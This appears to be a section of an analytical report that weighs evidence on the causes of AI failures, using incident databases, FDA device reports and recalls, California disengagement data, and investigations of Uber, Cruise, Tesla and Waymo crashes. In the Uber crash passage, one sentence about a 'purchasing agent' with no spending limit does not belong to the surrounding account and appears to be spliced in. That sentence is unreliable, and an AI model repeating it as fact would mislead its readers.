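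*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes a procedure meant to identify technical causes more precisely. A coder first records the system's goal, such as translation, which news stories nearly always reveal. The coder then infers what technology the system used, drawing on expert knowledge and earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal. Finally, the coder infers what probably went wrong from the goal and the technology. Each label is marked "known" or "potential".

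Pittaras and McGregor assigned an average of 3.78 technical failure causes to each incident in a first batch of 41. They marked 51% of all their labels, including those for the systems' goals, as only potential. Because the goals are usually obvious, the proportion among the causes was probably higher. The paper doesn't report each cause's share.

The database's editors have since applied the scheme to more incidents, and the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists the most common labels. "Generalization failure", in which a model does badly on cases unlike those it learned from, is a known cause in 68 incidents and a potential cause in 24. The next most common known cause is unsafe exposure or access, with 47 incidents. Generalization failure is another name for the distribution shift problem, so the most common label could count as either an environment failure or a model defect.

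These counts also overstate the number of independent diagnoses. For example, a coder who infers a translation system's technology from the labels on an earlier system will repeat any mistake in those labels.

### Cases that resist the categories

Hoffmann, a researcher at CSET, sorted incidents into six categories by how the harm came about. Three involve intent: people design an AI system to do harm, misuse one designed for something else, or attack one. The other three are unintentional. An "AI failure" is an error, malfunction, loss of performance or biased output. In a failure of human oversight, the people supervising a system miss its mistakes or don't overrule them. Integration harm occurs when a system works as intended but in an unsuitable setting.

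Hoffmann derived these mechanisms from a non-random set of more than 200 incidents, then checked them against a random sample of 200. AI failures were the largest group in the sample, with 89 incidents (45%). Accounting only for sampling error, the 95% confidence interval for the whole database is about 38% to 51%. In another 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether somebody had misused an ordinary model or built a harmful one. An incident could involve several mechanisms.

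Individual cases show why such figures are hard to convert into the three kinds of cause. Starbucks used a scheduling system that assigned shifts according to predicted store traffic. Workers got constantly changing hours at short notice, because the system was designed to save the company money and took no account of their need for predictable schedules. That is a clear specification failure, but Hoffmann classifies it as integration harm.

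A program that set home-care hours for disabled people in Arkansas is harder to classify. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and produced wrong results for more than 19% of those enrolled. Hoffmann lists it as an AI failure, but a hand-written formula could fail in the same way. If the program was such a formula, the cause was a faulty requirement or a programming mistake, since there was no trained model.

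COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, is hard to classify for a different reason. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. If nobody had asked for similar error rates across racial groups, the specification lacked a requirement. One could also argue that any competent system for advising judges would avoid such a disparity without being told, and that this is a model defect. Both readings are reasonable, and the classification of many of the 283 biased or harmful outputs in the table above depends on which one is used.

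Some incidents have all the causes at once. An English-testing company used voice recognition to catch people who sat the test for others. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. The company declared a result invalid only if two staff members agreed, which they did for more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled visas and began deportations. The software was defective, since it flagged nearly everyone. The company had also assumed that its reviewers would judge the recordings for themselves, but they appear to have deferred to the software. Apparently, no one had set a limit on the number of flags that would halt the process if exceeded. Hoffmann uses the case to illustrate failed oversight, which was one of several contributing causes.

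An incident can be both misuse and, in the terms used here, an environment failure. Antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens as "Jewish baby strollers", and Google's image search began showing the pictures to anyone who typed that phrase. The search matched the words in a query to words near images on web pages, and because no such product existed, the planted images were the only matches. The groups had deliberately created conditions in which a normally harmless method failed.

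CSET's *Key Takeaways From "The Mechanisms of AI Harm"* warns that measures aimed only at the model are not enough to address risks that arise from how people and organisations use AI. The random sample supports this. Of the 200 incidents, 111 had no AI failure among their mechanisms, and a more accurate model would have done little to prevent most of those, although better safeguards in a model might have stopped some of the misuse. The warning would hold even if specification and environment failures were a minority, however, and AI system failure was still the most common single mechanism in the sample.

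### Systems that did not work

The same evidence also supports the view, which Raji and colleagues argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), that many deployed AI systems do not work. If they are right, blaming failures on unforeseen conditions and incomplete requirements may excuse products that were never good enough. Hoffmann similarly interprets the 89 AI failures as a sign that people keep deploying AI for purposes it cannot yet reliably serve.

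This view has considerable merit. In its three years of use, the voice-recognition software failed on ordinary recordings of the kind it was meant to judge, not under rare conditions. The AI Incident Database also contains at least eleven incidents in which facial recognition systems failed at their whole task, recognising faces, and this led to a wrongful arrest.

But "it did not work" leaves the cause open. The voice-recognition software might have failed because its model was poor, or because test centres made recordings of a quality that its developers had not expected. These problems would need different repairs, and the published accounts do not establish which one occurred. The decision to deploy the software is another possible cause. Hoffmann infers that when a system fails in ordinary conditions, even though people used it as its developers instructed, either the available tests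 were inadequate or somebody did not carry them out. A buyer who had required a trial on a few hundred recordings would have noticed the 97% at once.

In such a case, the missing trial and the model's poor performance are both contributing causes. Raji and colleagues' reading therefore weakens the claim that most incidents involve no model defect, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that specification failures usually contribute.

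### Reports on medical devices

Medical device reports offer a check on the news-based evidence because American law requires people close to the events to file them. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a moderate- or high-risk device may have contributed to a death or injury. They must also report malfunctions that could have contributed to one. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

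Researchers searched MAUDE for devices that use machine learning and found 266 events between January 2015 and October 2021. Manufacturers reported 241 of them. The researchers assigned each event one main cause. Problems with the data going into the device accounted for 82%, problems within the device for 11%, and problems in how people used it for 7%. The problems within the device included 25 algorithm errors, about 9% of all events.

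In one of the algorithm errors, a program that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from scans found no significant problem in a patient who had just had a heart attack. A second analysis gave much lower values, and the patient needed an emergency procedure.

These figures support the claim less strongly than they first appear to. The algorithm was at fault in fewer than one event in ten, but much of the 82% consists of scanners failing to produce a usable image, with scans that stopped halfway or came out cut off or marked with artefacts. These events count as environment failures if the scanner is treated as a tool the algorithm depends on. But the scanner is also part of the device the hospital bought, so they can equally be counted as ordinary equipment faults that would have happened if the machine had contained no AI.

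A single mammography device also accounted for 184 of the 266 events, leaving 82 among the other 24 devices. If none of the 25 algorithm errors came from the mammography device, the algorithm was at fault in 30% of those 82 events. One unreliable device can change what the data appear to show about machine learning in general.

Use problems were rarer than device problems but more often harmful. Ten of the 18 use problems harmed a patient (56%), compared with 33 of the 248 device problems (13%), so a use problem was about four times as likely to cause harm. Device problems still accounted for most of the 43 harmful events. In more than half of the 43, the harm was extra X-ray exposure, mostly because staff had to repeat a scan.

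The reporting rules may explain part of the fourfold difference. A manufacturer must report a dangerous malfunction even if nobody was hurt, but does not necessarily have to report a mistake in use that hurt nobody. Harmless use problems would then be missing from the data, making use problems look more dangerous overall than they are.

Two events involved deaths. In one, staff had used their own settings on an ultrasound machine instead of the manufacturer's, and the scan missed a leaking heart valve. Nobody knows how much the delay in treatment affected the outcome. This fits the definition of an environment failure fairly well, because the machine ran under conditions its manufacturer had not set. In the other, an anonymous reporter alleged that an insulin-dosing system lowered patients' blood sugar too fast and linked this to a death, which the manufacturer could not confirm. This would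 be a specification failure if the designers chose the wrong target and a defect if the system overshot a sensible one, but the report doesn't contain enough information to tell which.

An algorithm's errors are also easier to miss than a scanner that stops working. A wrong reading looks like a right one until somebody repeats the test, as happened with the heart patient, and many patients are never retested. MAUDE therefore probably understates model defects, and nobody can calculate by how much from the reports. Cohen (2025) examined adverse events for about 950 AI devices and concluded that the existing system is insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness.

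### Recalls

A recall should be better evidence, because the manufacturer has investigated the problem and given a reason. Several recent studies have tallied these reasons, and their results seem to conflict.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 40 of them, some repeatedly, for a total of 113 recalls. Software issues caused 85 of the recalls (75%), but this category includes problems that ordinary programs also have, such as delays in starting hardware and scans that the system lost or sent to several patients. It also includes wrong drug doses, which could come from a trained model or from an error in the code around it.

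*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* compares the root causes recorded for AI devices with those for other devices. The five most common causes account for 86% of AI device recalls, 73% of recalls related to software in general and just over 60% of recalls of all devices cleared by the same route. The causes are much the same in each group. The design of the device or its software accounts for half of the AI recalls, but "design" can mean that the designers set out to build the wrong thing or that they built the right thing badly, so this half could include many specification failures or very few.

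Other researchers grouped recalls by what the device did wrong. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* linked 182 recalls to 60 of 950 AI devices. It reports that the most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delay or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A defective model would be expected to make diagnostic errors, but a miscalibrated sensor can also cause them.

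Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices and examined the problems people had reported with them. The most frequent type was a failure to use the software as the manufacturer expected, reported for 12 recalled devices. Problems with the software's operation were reported for 11 and unexpected or doubtful output for 10. These counts are too small and too close together to rank the three types. The study does suggest that problems of use, operation and output are about equally common among recalled devices, so none can be dismissed as rare.

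Ren and Caiani also found that manufacturers had recalled 29 of 239 (12%) products that combine software with a physical device. The AI in these products depends on hardware that can fail, which is consistent with the many faulty scans in MAUDE.

None of the recall studies categorizes faults in the trained model separately from faults in the surrounding program. They do show a large group of incidents caused by conventional faults in the software and equipment around the model, which the claim tends to leave out. If these count as environment failures, then specification and environment failures make up a comfortable majority of the medical device cases. If they are excluded because they have little to do with AI, the remaining cases are too few and too vaguely described to support a majority of any kind.

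### What the reports leave out

A more basic weakness of reports based on news coverage is that reporters seldom find out why a system failed. Richards and colleagues conclude that the AI Incident Database falls short of its original aim of helping engineers avoid one another's mistakes, and is more useful as a record of how companies and the public respond to harm. Developers could explain the failures but rarely do; only 48 of the 962 incidents had any official response. For comparison, Richards and colleagues cite a study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. That study identified 24 sources of risk, using the published findings of official investigators and other reports.

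Turri (2026) says in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, slides for a workshop at the US standards agency, that observers often can't tell what caused an incident from a system's visible behaviour. Turri suggests a compulsory government repository of first-hand reports that investigators could check, and an anonymous channel for engineers. Such reports would naturally include the agent logs and tool records that Ezell and colleagues recommend.

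Deliberate misuse also distorts the shares. MIT's scheme classifies 416 incidents in the AI Incident Database as intentional, 560 as unintentional and 12 as other. When someone uses an image generator to make fake pornography of a classmate, the instruction is clear and the model follows it, so the case is of little use in estimating the split between specification, environment and model failures. Such cases are especially common in newer data. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), an analysis of 499 incidents, traces most of them to the way people used the systems, often with harm to someone other than the user.

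Removing these cases would change the results, but the published totals are not detailed enough to show by how much. Taking the 242 malicious incidents out of the 874 that Gao and colleagues coded leaves 632. The share of those labeled as having an unreliable model could be anywhere from 31% to 70%, depending on how many of the malicious incidents also had that label. It is probably nearer the top of the range, since an image generator that produces a convincing fake is working reliably.

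News editors' choices also affect the shares. Hoffmann warns that the press favours striking events and current controversies, so quieter harms from systems that work but are used in the wrong setting may be missing. If model defects and specification failures caused equal numbers of incidents, but newspapers reported one in ten model defects and one in 100 specification failures, a database that classified every report correctly would attribute 91% of incidents to model defects. The bias could equally run the other way if a company's foolish decision makes a better story than a confusing technical error.

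Finally, neither the news-based databases nor the medical reports record how often people used the same systems and nothing went wrong. Without that number, a common feature of incidents can look like a cause even if it is just as common in ordinary use. Suppose that 90 of 100 agent incidents began with a vague instruction. If 90% of all agent tasks begin with a vague instruction, then vagueness made no difference to the risk. If only half of them do, an incident was nine times as likely after a vague instruction as after a clear one. The studies of recalls do include the number of devices the FDA had authorised, but that number counts a device that one clinic switches on twice a year the same as one that reads thousands of scans a day.

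## What disengagement reports from self-driving cars show

Companies testing automated vehicles on California's public roads must report how far they drive, a figure that incident databases lack. Until 2026 they also had to report every disengagement, which occurs when a vehicle leaves automated mode because the system hands over control or the test driver takes over. Companies have filed many thousands of these reports, each with a description of the cause. Researchers who tally the causes usually attribute a clear majority of disengagements to the vehicle's own technology, which seems to count against the claim that most failures come from specifications and environments.

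### What companies had to report

California's reporting rule came into force in September 2014. Its last version, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of automated mode after the technology failed, or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. By 1 January each year, companies had to report on the 12 months to the end of November. For each disengagement, they had to give the type of road, whether a driver was present, who or what initiated it, and the cause in language that a non-technical person could understand.

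The company running the test wrote this description. The rule listed things to mention, such as weather, road surface, construction and collisions, but *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) points out that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) did not require uniform terms for causes. Entries reproduced in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) show how much the wording varied. Nissan wrote that a car "didn't see the lead vehicle". Volkswagen wrote "watchdog error", which means that a timer had detected that a program was no longer responding. Waymo, Google's self-driving company, wrote "Disengage for a recklessly behaving road user". The same near miss could have produced either Nissan's entry, which describes a mistake by the car, or Waymo's, which describes another road user's conduct.

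Companies also reused their wording. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, found only 312 different descriptions in the 6,584 reports for 2023, because each company generally followed its own templates. In one, the driver took over because the car was too close to the edge of the lane, and the root cause was "object, lane detection or other issue", which could cover almost anything. Ward also cites a project that tried to build virtual test scenarios from the reports up to 2022 and found that many lacked enough information to reconstruct the situation.

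### The rules since 2026

In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the California DMV announced regulations, approved on 28 April 2026, that abolish the annual disengagement report. Under the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies testing with a driver must instead file a monthly report of system failures, meaning malfunctions that prevent the system from driving reliably. The report must include every case in which a test driver took over in response to such a failure. This requirement starts 120 days after the regulations take effect, which would be 26 August 2026 if they took effect on the day of approval.

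The old reports did not cover commercially deployed vehicles. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, a trade article on the December 2025 draft, describes quarterly reports of system failures for those vehicles. The last annual disengagement reports are probably those for the year to 30 November 2025, which the DMV released with *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026).

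In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV says it dropped disengagement reporting because the reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The DMV describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, but the rule's text covered only failures and takeovers required for safety. If some companies followed the narrow reading and others the broad one, their counts measured different things.

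The new form has set categories for causes: software, hardware, other road users, weather, road surface or traffic, construction, loss of communication, and other emergencies or collisions. These should make the wording more consistent, but they will not separate specification failures from model defects, because a "software issue" could be either. Some specification failures may also go unreported, because companies have to report only malfunctions. The definition of a malfunction includes degraded performance, though, so much will depend on how companies interpret it.

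The new hard-braking reports may be more helpful. Companies must report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, along with the type of object the system perceived. One option is "no recognized object", which would at least point investigators towards possible perception errors.

### How researchers counted the causes

Banerjee and colleagues studied 5,328 disengagements between September 2014 and November 2016, when 144 vehicles from 12 companies drove 1,116,605 miles in automated mode. A program compared the description of each disengagement with lists of key phrases and chose the fault label with the most matches. They attributed 64% of disengagements to machine learning. About 44% of all disengagements involved perception, which recognises what is around the car, and about 20% involved planning and control, which decide how the car should move. Faults in computer hardware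 and ordinary software accounted for about 34%.

The 64% figure appears to be based on only 1,431 of the 5,328 disengagements. The published breakdown covers five companies, but Banerjee and colleagues set Tesla's figures aside because most of its disengagements had no identifiable cause. Averaging the shares for the other four (Delphi, Nissan, Volkswagen and Waymo), weighted by each company's number of disengagements, gives 64%. The breakdown omits Mercedes-Benz and Bosch, which together reported 3,427 disengagements, nearly two-thirds of the total.

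The four companies also differed greatly, with machine learning accounting for 88% of disengagements at Delphi and 3% at Volkswagen. All of Volkswagen's disengagements were automatic, so its reports could include only problems that the car's own systems detected, such as a frozen program. A test driver can notice that the software has missed a pedestrian, but the software usually can't. A company that reports few takeovers by drivers will therefore tend to report few model defects.

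Banerjee and colleagues also define machine-learning faults broadly. They include construction zones, emergency vehicles, rain and sun glare because the perception system has to interpret them. They also include situations the designers had not provided for, which could equally be specification or environment failures. The companies had not disclosed how their systems worked, so the researchers reconstructed a typical design from technical documents. Some of the planning faults may have been in handwritten code.

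*Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2021) covers the reports from 2014 to 2020. Three student workers labelled causes and effects in the descriptions, and the researchers trained a language model to do the same. They excluded very short descriptions and all reports from Apple and Uber, which repeated the same information on a huge scale. Uber's sample entry reads "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion". That left 14,282 reports, and they tabulated 9,511 events by both cause and initiator.

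Zhang and colleagues attributed 7,196 of those 9,511 events (76%) to the vehicle's own system, 1,872 (20%) to human factors and 443 (5%) to the environment or other causes. Test drivers initiated 7,761 of the events (82%). Zhang and colleagues describe the system events as errors in perception, localization and mapping, planning and control, but 989 of them were in a general category for system faults. The other 6,207, or 65% of all events, were in categories for the named functions.

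Ward's program grouped the descriptions for 2023 by topic, and Ward then named each group by hand. The largest group contained 3,566 reports (54%) in which the car's decisions departed from expected safe behaviour. Ward attributed 1,926 of these (29% of all reports) to incorrect predictions that led to an unsatisfactory motion plan. These reports suggest model defects, because trained models typically predict what other road users will do. But companies reuse their descriptions, so a few sentences from one or two companies could account for most of the 1,926.

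### Disengagements before crashes

Song and colleagues examined 168 crashes in California between 2015 and 2019 in which the vehicle was in automated mode until the collision or until a disengagement just before it. Of these, 41 involved a disengagement.

| Cause of disengagement | Number of crashes |
|---|---|
| Precaution by the test driver | 19 |
| Reckless road user | 16 |
| Unwanted movement of the vehicle | 3 |
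| Planned as part of a test | 2 |
| Error by the test driver | 1 |

Song and colleagues attributed none of the 41 to a problem with perception, hardware or software. But they also cite a study in which Boggs and colleagues attributed 89% of disengagements in general to system issues.

One reason is that few disengagements lead to a crash. Banerjee and colleagues counted one accident for every 127 disengagements. If a car fails to see an obstacle but the test driver brakes in time, the event doesn't appear in Song's data, which includes only the crashes that the driver could not prevent. A test driver can stop the car from hitting something but can do little about a vehicle coming up from behind, and in 92% of the 168 crashes another road user hit the test vehicle. So even if model defects were common on the road, successful takeovers would keep many of them out of the crash data.

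The share of failures attributed to machine learning depends just as much on the labels. Banerjee and colleagues classified Waymo's phrase about a recklessly behaving road user as a machine-learning fault, while Song and colleagues put reckless road users in a separate category. Under the first rule, and counting the three unwanted movements, machine learning contributed to 19 of the 41 crashes (46%). Another 19 involved precautionary takeovers, for which we know only that the driver was worried, not why. If the car's behaviour prompted all of them, the share rises to 93%.

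Companies may also have had different incentives for the two kinds of report. They had to report a collision within ten business days, when blame and compensation could still be in dispute, so they had a reason to emphasise the driver's caution or the other motorist's recklessness. The annual list posed less risk to them because it covered events in which nobody was hurt. The studies do not show that companies slanted their reports, but any slant could have affected the causes that Song and colleagues assigned, because they relied on collision reports when a disengagement was missing from the annual list.

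### One entry with three possible causes

Suppose a company reports that "perception failed to detect debris" and the test driver took over. If the debris was a ladder on a dry motorway in daylight, and the detector had seen many ladders in training, missing it was a model defect. But the debris might have been a strip of tyre 10 centimetres high, and the engineers might have told the system to ignore anything lower than 15 centimetres so that it would not brake for plastic bags. In that case, the system did what they had specified, and the requirement was wrong.

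The debris could also have been branches blown onto the road by a storm, and the company might have designed the car only for fair weather. That would be an environment failure, because the storm was outside the car's operational design domain, although an investigator would also ask why the car was still driving itself. The company could file the same entry in all three cases, because "perception" identifies the part that failed and not the reason. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the environment can cause failures in perception, planning and control. An investigator would need the written requirements, the design domain and the sensor recording to tell the cases apart.

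The table below shows how the 76% figure from Zhang and colleagues changes under different assumptions about such cases. The fractions are illustrative because the public reports lack the evidence needed to measure them.

| Assumption | Events blamed on the driving system | Share of 9,511 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 7,196 | 76% |
| Half of the 1,320 perception events had a specification or environment cause instead | 6,536 | 69% |
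| The 989 general system faults did not involve a trained model | 6,207 | 65% |
| Both of these changes | 5,547 | 58% |
| General faults removed, and a quarter of the events in the named functions relabelled | 4,655 | 49% |
| As published, plus half of the 1,534 events attributed to the test driver | 7,963 | 84% |

The last row allows for errors in the other direction. Many of the events attributed to the test driver were cases of discomfort, and a driver may be uncomfortable because the car is driving badly. Still, once we remove the general faults, model defects are no longer the majority if we relabel just under a quarter of the remaining system events. The 64% from Banerjee and colleagues is even more sensitive, and would fall to 42% if half of their perception events had another cause.

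These calculations assign each disengagement a single cause. If they counted every contributing cause, the share for specification and environment could rise without the model's share falling. The reports are good evidence that something often went wrong in perception, planning or control, but they do not establish that model defects outnumber the other causes.

### Why the counts measure caution

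A disengagement means that a driver or a program decided not to continue in automated mode. Usually no harm followed, and the report does not show whether any would have followed if the car had stayed in that mode. A company could estimate this by simulating the next few seconds without the takeover. The new regulations require companies to report system failures even when such simulations predict no harm, but the public reports still won't show which failures were dangerous.

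The number of disengagements also depends on how companies instruct their drivers. Suppose two companies test identical cars on the same streets. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and the other tells them to wait until a collision looks likely. The first company will report far more disengagements, although its testing is probably safer.

Disengagement rates can differ enormously between companies. Ajao and Oludamilare (2023), in *Safety Challenges and Analysis of Autonomous Electric Vehicle Development*, count 159,870 disengagements in California from 2014 to 2018. Apple reported 48% of them and Uber 44%, while Google drove 73% of the 3.7 million miles. Apple had about one disengagement per mile, whereas Waymo had about one per 2,300 miles in the earlier data from Banerjee and colleagues. Apple's cars may well have been worse, but Ajao and Oludamilare warn that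 companies may interpret the term "disengagement" differently, and the DMV says it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

This also affects any breakdown of causes that combines several companies' reports. If Zhang and colleagues had kept Apple and Uber, those companies' stock phrases would have largely determined the result. Leaving them out was sensible, but the 76% therefore describes only a small minority of the disengagements reported in those years.

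The mileage figures can't show whether a condition such as rain made disengagements more likely. Companies reported the miles each vehicle drove each month, but the rule did not require them to break down the total by weather, type of road or traffic.

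## What investigations of self-driving crashes and recalls show

Investigators of a serious crash can obtain much of what a disengagement report leaves out, including the vehicle's logs and the design decisions behind its software. Two American agencies publish their findings. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety, and manufacturers must file a recall report with it when they find a safety defect. A recall of a driverless car is usually a software update.

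### A pedestrian outside a crossing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crossing. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the road had street lighting and was dry, so bad weather played no part.

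The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Smart Cities Dive reports that the software then changed its classification of her several times, between labels such as "vehicle" and "other", and so could not predict her path. With each new label, the software disregarded her earlier movements and treated someone who had been walking steadily across several lanes as an object that had just appeared. It never identified her as a pedestrian, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*.

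The design also "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the NTSB finding quoted by Rappler. When the software detected, 1.2 seconds before impact, that a collision was imminent, it did not brake hard. Uber had designed it this way to avoid violent stops for false alarms, and relied on the human operator to handle real emergencies.

The car was travelling at about 43 mph and hit her at about 39 mph. If it had braked hard for a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, from the moment the software recognised the danger, it would still have hit her, but at about 15 mph if the brakes had taken full effect at once, or 25 mph after a delay of 0.3 seconds. The crash would have done less harm without the restraint on braking, so the restraint was a contributing cause.

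Uber had not designed the software to account for people outside crossings, which was a specification failure, but correcting that alone might not have been enough. If the labels had still kept changing, the software would still have had no steady path to predict. Correcting only the labels might not have been enough either. Software that recognised a pedestrian at once but still assumed that pedestrians crossed only at crossings might have predicted that she would stay out of its lane. The purchasing agent also had two faults, since it had no spending limit and would have ignored one.

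Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified her correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact, Fortune (2019) reports. This resembles a counterfactual rerun, but Uber had changed the software extensively by then, so the result shows that the old software contributed to the crash but not which of its faults mattered most. No sensor or computer had broken, so the crash involved the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers.

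NTSB's *Highway Accident Report* lists the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because of a mobile phone, rather than either software fault. Fortune adds that the operator was watching a video, that Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit running the tests had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. A coder who recorded only the probable cause would classify the crash as human error, not as a specification failure, an environment failure or a model defect.

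### Pulling over after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the next lane, where a Cruise robotaxi could not stop in time and also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled over as programmed, dragging her 20 feet, according to Autoblog (2023).

Cruise's rule that the car should get out of traffic after a collision was sensible in general, but it needed an exception for a person under the car. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise described the defect as a collision detection system that might cause the car to pull over when it should stay where it is.

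The software also made a perception error. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that it had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Either a rule to stay still after any uncertain collision or a correct reading of the impact would probably have prevented the dragging, but neither would have prevented the two earlier impacts. A crash like this contains several incidents, which may have different causes.

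Cruise estimated that, without the software update, its cars could have had another such crash, with a risk of serious injury, every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. If each of the 950 recalled cars had driven 50,000 miles a year, that would have meant one crash about every eleven weeks to two years. Designers of a large fleet should therefore expect conditions that are too rare for any individual driver to plan for.

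TechCrunch (2024) reports that Cruise executives withheld important details of the crash from regulators. Investigators can separate causes better than someone reading disengagement forms can, but they still depend on the company for most of the records, so their evidence can be incomplete.

### Driver assistance on the wrong kind of road

In March 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran under a lorry's trailer at 69 mph as the lorry crossed a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. The Tesla's driver died. The driver had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before the crash, and the system detected no hands on the wheel for almost eight seconds leading up to it.

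The NTSB blamed the crash on the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It also criticised Tesla for failing to limit Autopilot to its operational design domain, the conditions for which the company had designed it. Tesla intended automatic steering for roads without crossing traffic, but the software let drivers turn it on elsewhere.

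The missing limit was a specification failure, and the crossing lorry was outside the conditions Autopilot was designed for. The danger was already known, because another Tesla on Autopilot had hit a lorry crossing its path in 2016. The NTSB had then recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Autopilot did not brake for the trailer in 2019, but that is a model defect only if a driver-assistance system is expected to cope with roads that its maker has excluded.

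### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recalls cover a wider range of situations than these three crashes. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts a June 2026 recall over construction zones as the company's sixth, and Waymo filed two more on 19 November 2026, for a total of at least eight.

The regulator's form has a field for a "description of the cause". Waymo left it empty or entered "not reported" in all six filings up to July 2026, as Cruise had done in 2023. Readers have to infer the causes from the description of the defect, the chronology and the remedy. The table lists causes inferred this way for the eight recalls and for the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, which did not lead to a recall. Its last column gives the kinds of cause without which each event would probably not have happened. "Model" covers any fault in how the car recognised things, predicted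 their movement or chose what to do, because Waymo rarely discloses which parts of its software are trained.

| What the vehicle met | What the fix changed | Harm | Kinds of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup towed at an angle, December 2023 | Software behaviour | Two low-speed contacts, no injuries | Both |
| Utility pole in an alley, May 2024 | Map and software behaviour | Damage to the car | Both |
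| Chains and gates, 2022 to 2024 | Software behaviour | 16 collisions, no injuries | Model |
| Stopped school buses, autumn 2025 | Priorities in the software | 12 citations, no collisions | Both |
| Dark traffic lights, December 2025 | Information about power cuts, and rules for asking staff | Blocked streets | Specification or environment |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Approved operating conditions and map (interim) | Empty car entered flood water | Specification or environment |
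| Freeway construction zones, April and May 2026 | Recognition, priorities, speed and operations | 13 entries, no injuries | Both |
| Closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | No freeway driving (interim) | 11 entries, no collisions | Model |
| Officer directing traffic, 2026 | Software behaviour | One collision | Model |

The utility pole recall is the clearest example of a joint cause. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed four conditions that all had to be true for a collision: the pole stood within the road's boundaries, with no hard edge on the map between it and the driveable surface; the perception system had given the pole a low "damage score"; the pole lay in the car's intended path, in this case because the car was pulling over; and there was nothing else nearby that the car would have steered around. Because the edge was missing, the map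 did not meet Waymo's own specifications and gave the car faulty information about its surroundings. Waymo corrected both the map and the software.

Koopman (2024), in *The Waymo utility pole crash*, suspects that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble but failed when it had to pull over there. Koopman also asks how a low damage score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing. The filing contains no answer, and a missing test is often the cause that a company is most reluctant to record.

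Two Waymo vehicles collided with the same towed pickup a few minutes apart. A tow truck was driving straight along a shared turning lane, pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may have wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Waymo called the arrangement exceptionally rare, which is a fair reason to record an environment failure. But the prediction error counts too, because a careful driver who cannot tell where a vehicle is going leaves it plenty of room. The second collision adds almost no new information about causes, because both cars ran the same software and met the same truck.

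Chains and gates are common in car parks, so collisions with them are harder to excuse as rare cases. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with such barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. Waymo attributed them to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded, which covers most of what a driving system does. Waymo had already identified the problem when NHTSA began its inquiry in May 2024. It says the updated software "significantly reduced" the likelihood of these collisions, as one would expect from an improved model, whereas a corrected rule would more often remove a fault completely.

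The flooded road is nearly the opposite case, because perception worked. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo explained that an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. On faster roads, the software might slow for flooding without stopping. As far as the filing shows, the software lacked a requirement to stop. Flooding was no longer unforeseen, since crews had pulled another unoccupied Waymo from high water on 4 April, 16 days earlier, according to Traffic Technology Today. Waymo's interim fix narrowed the operational design domain by keeping its cars away from places and times with a high flood risk, and left changes to the car's response to water for later.

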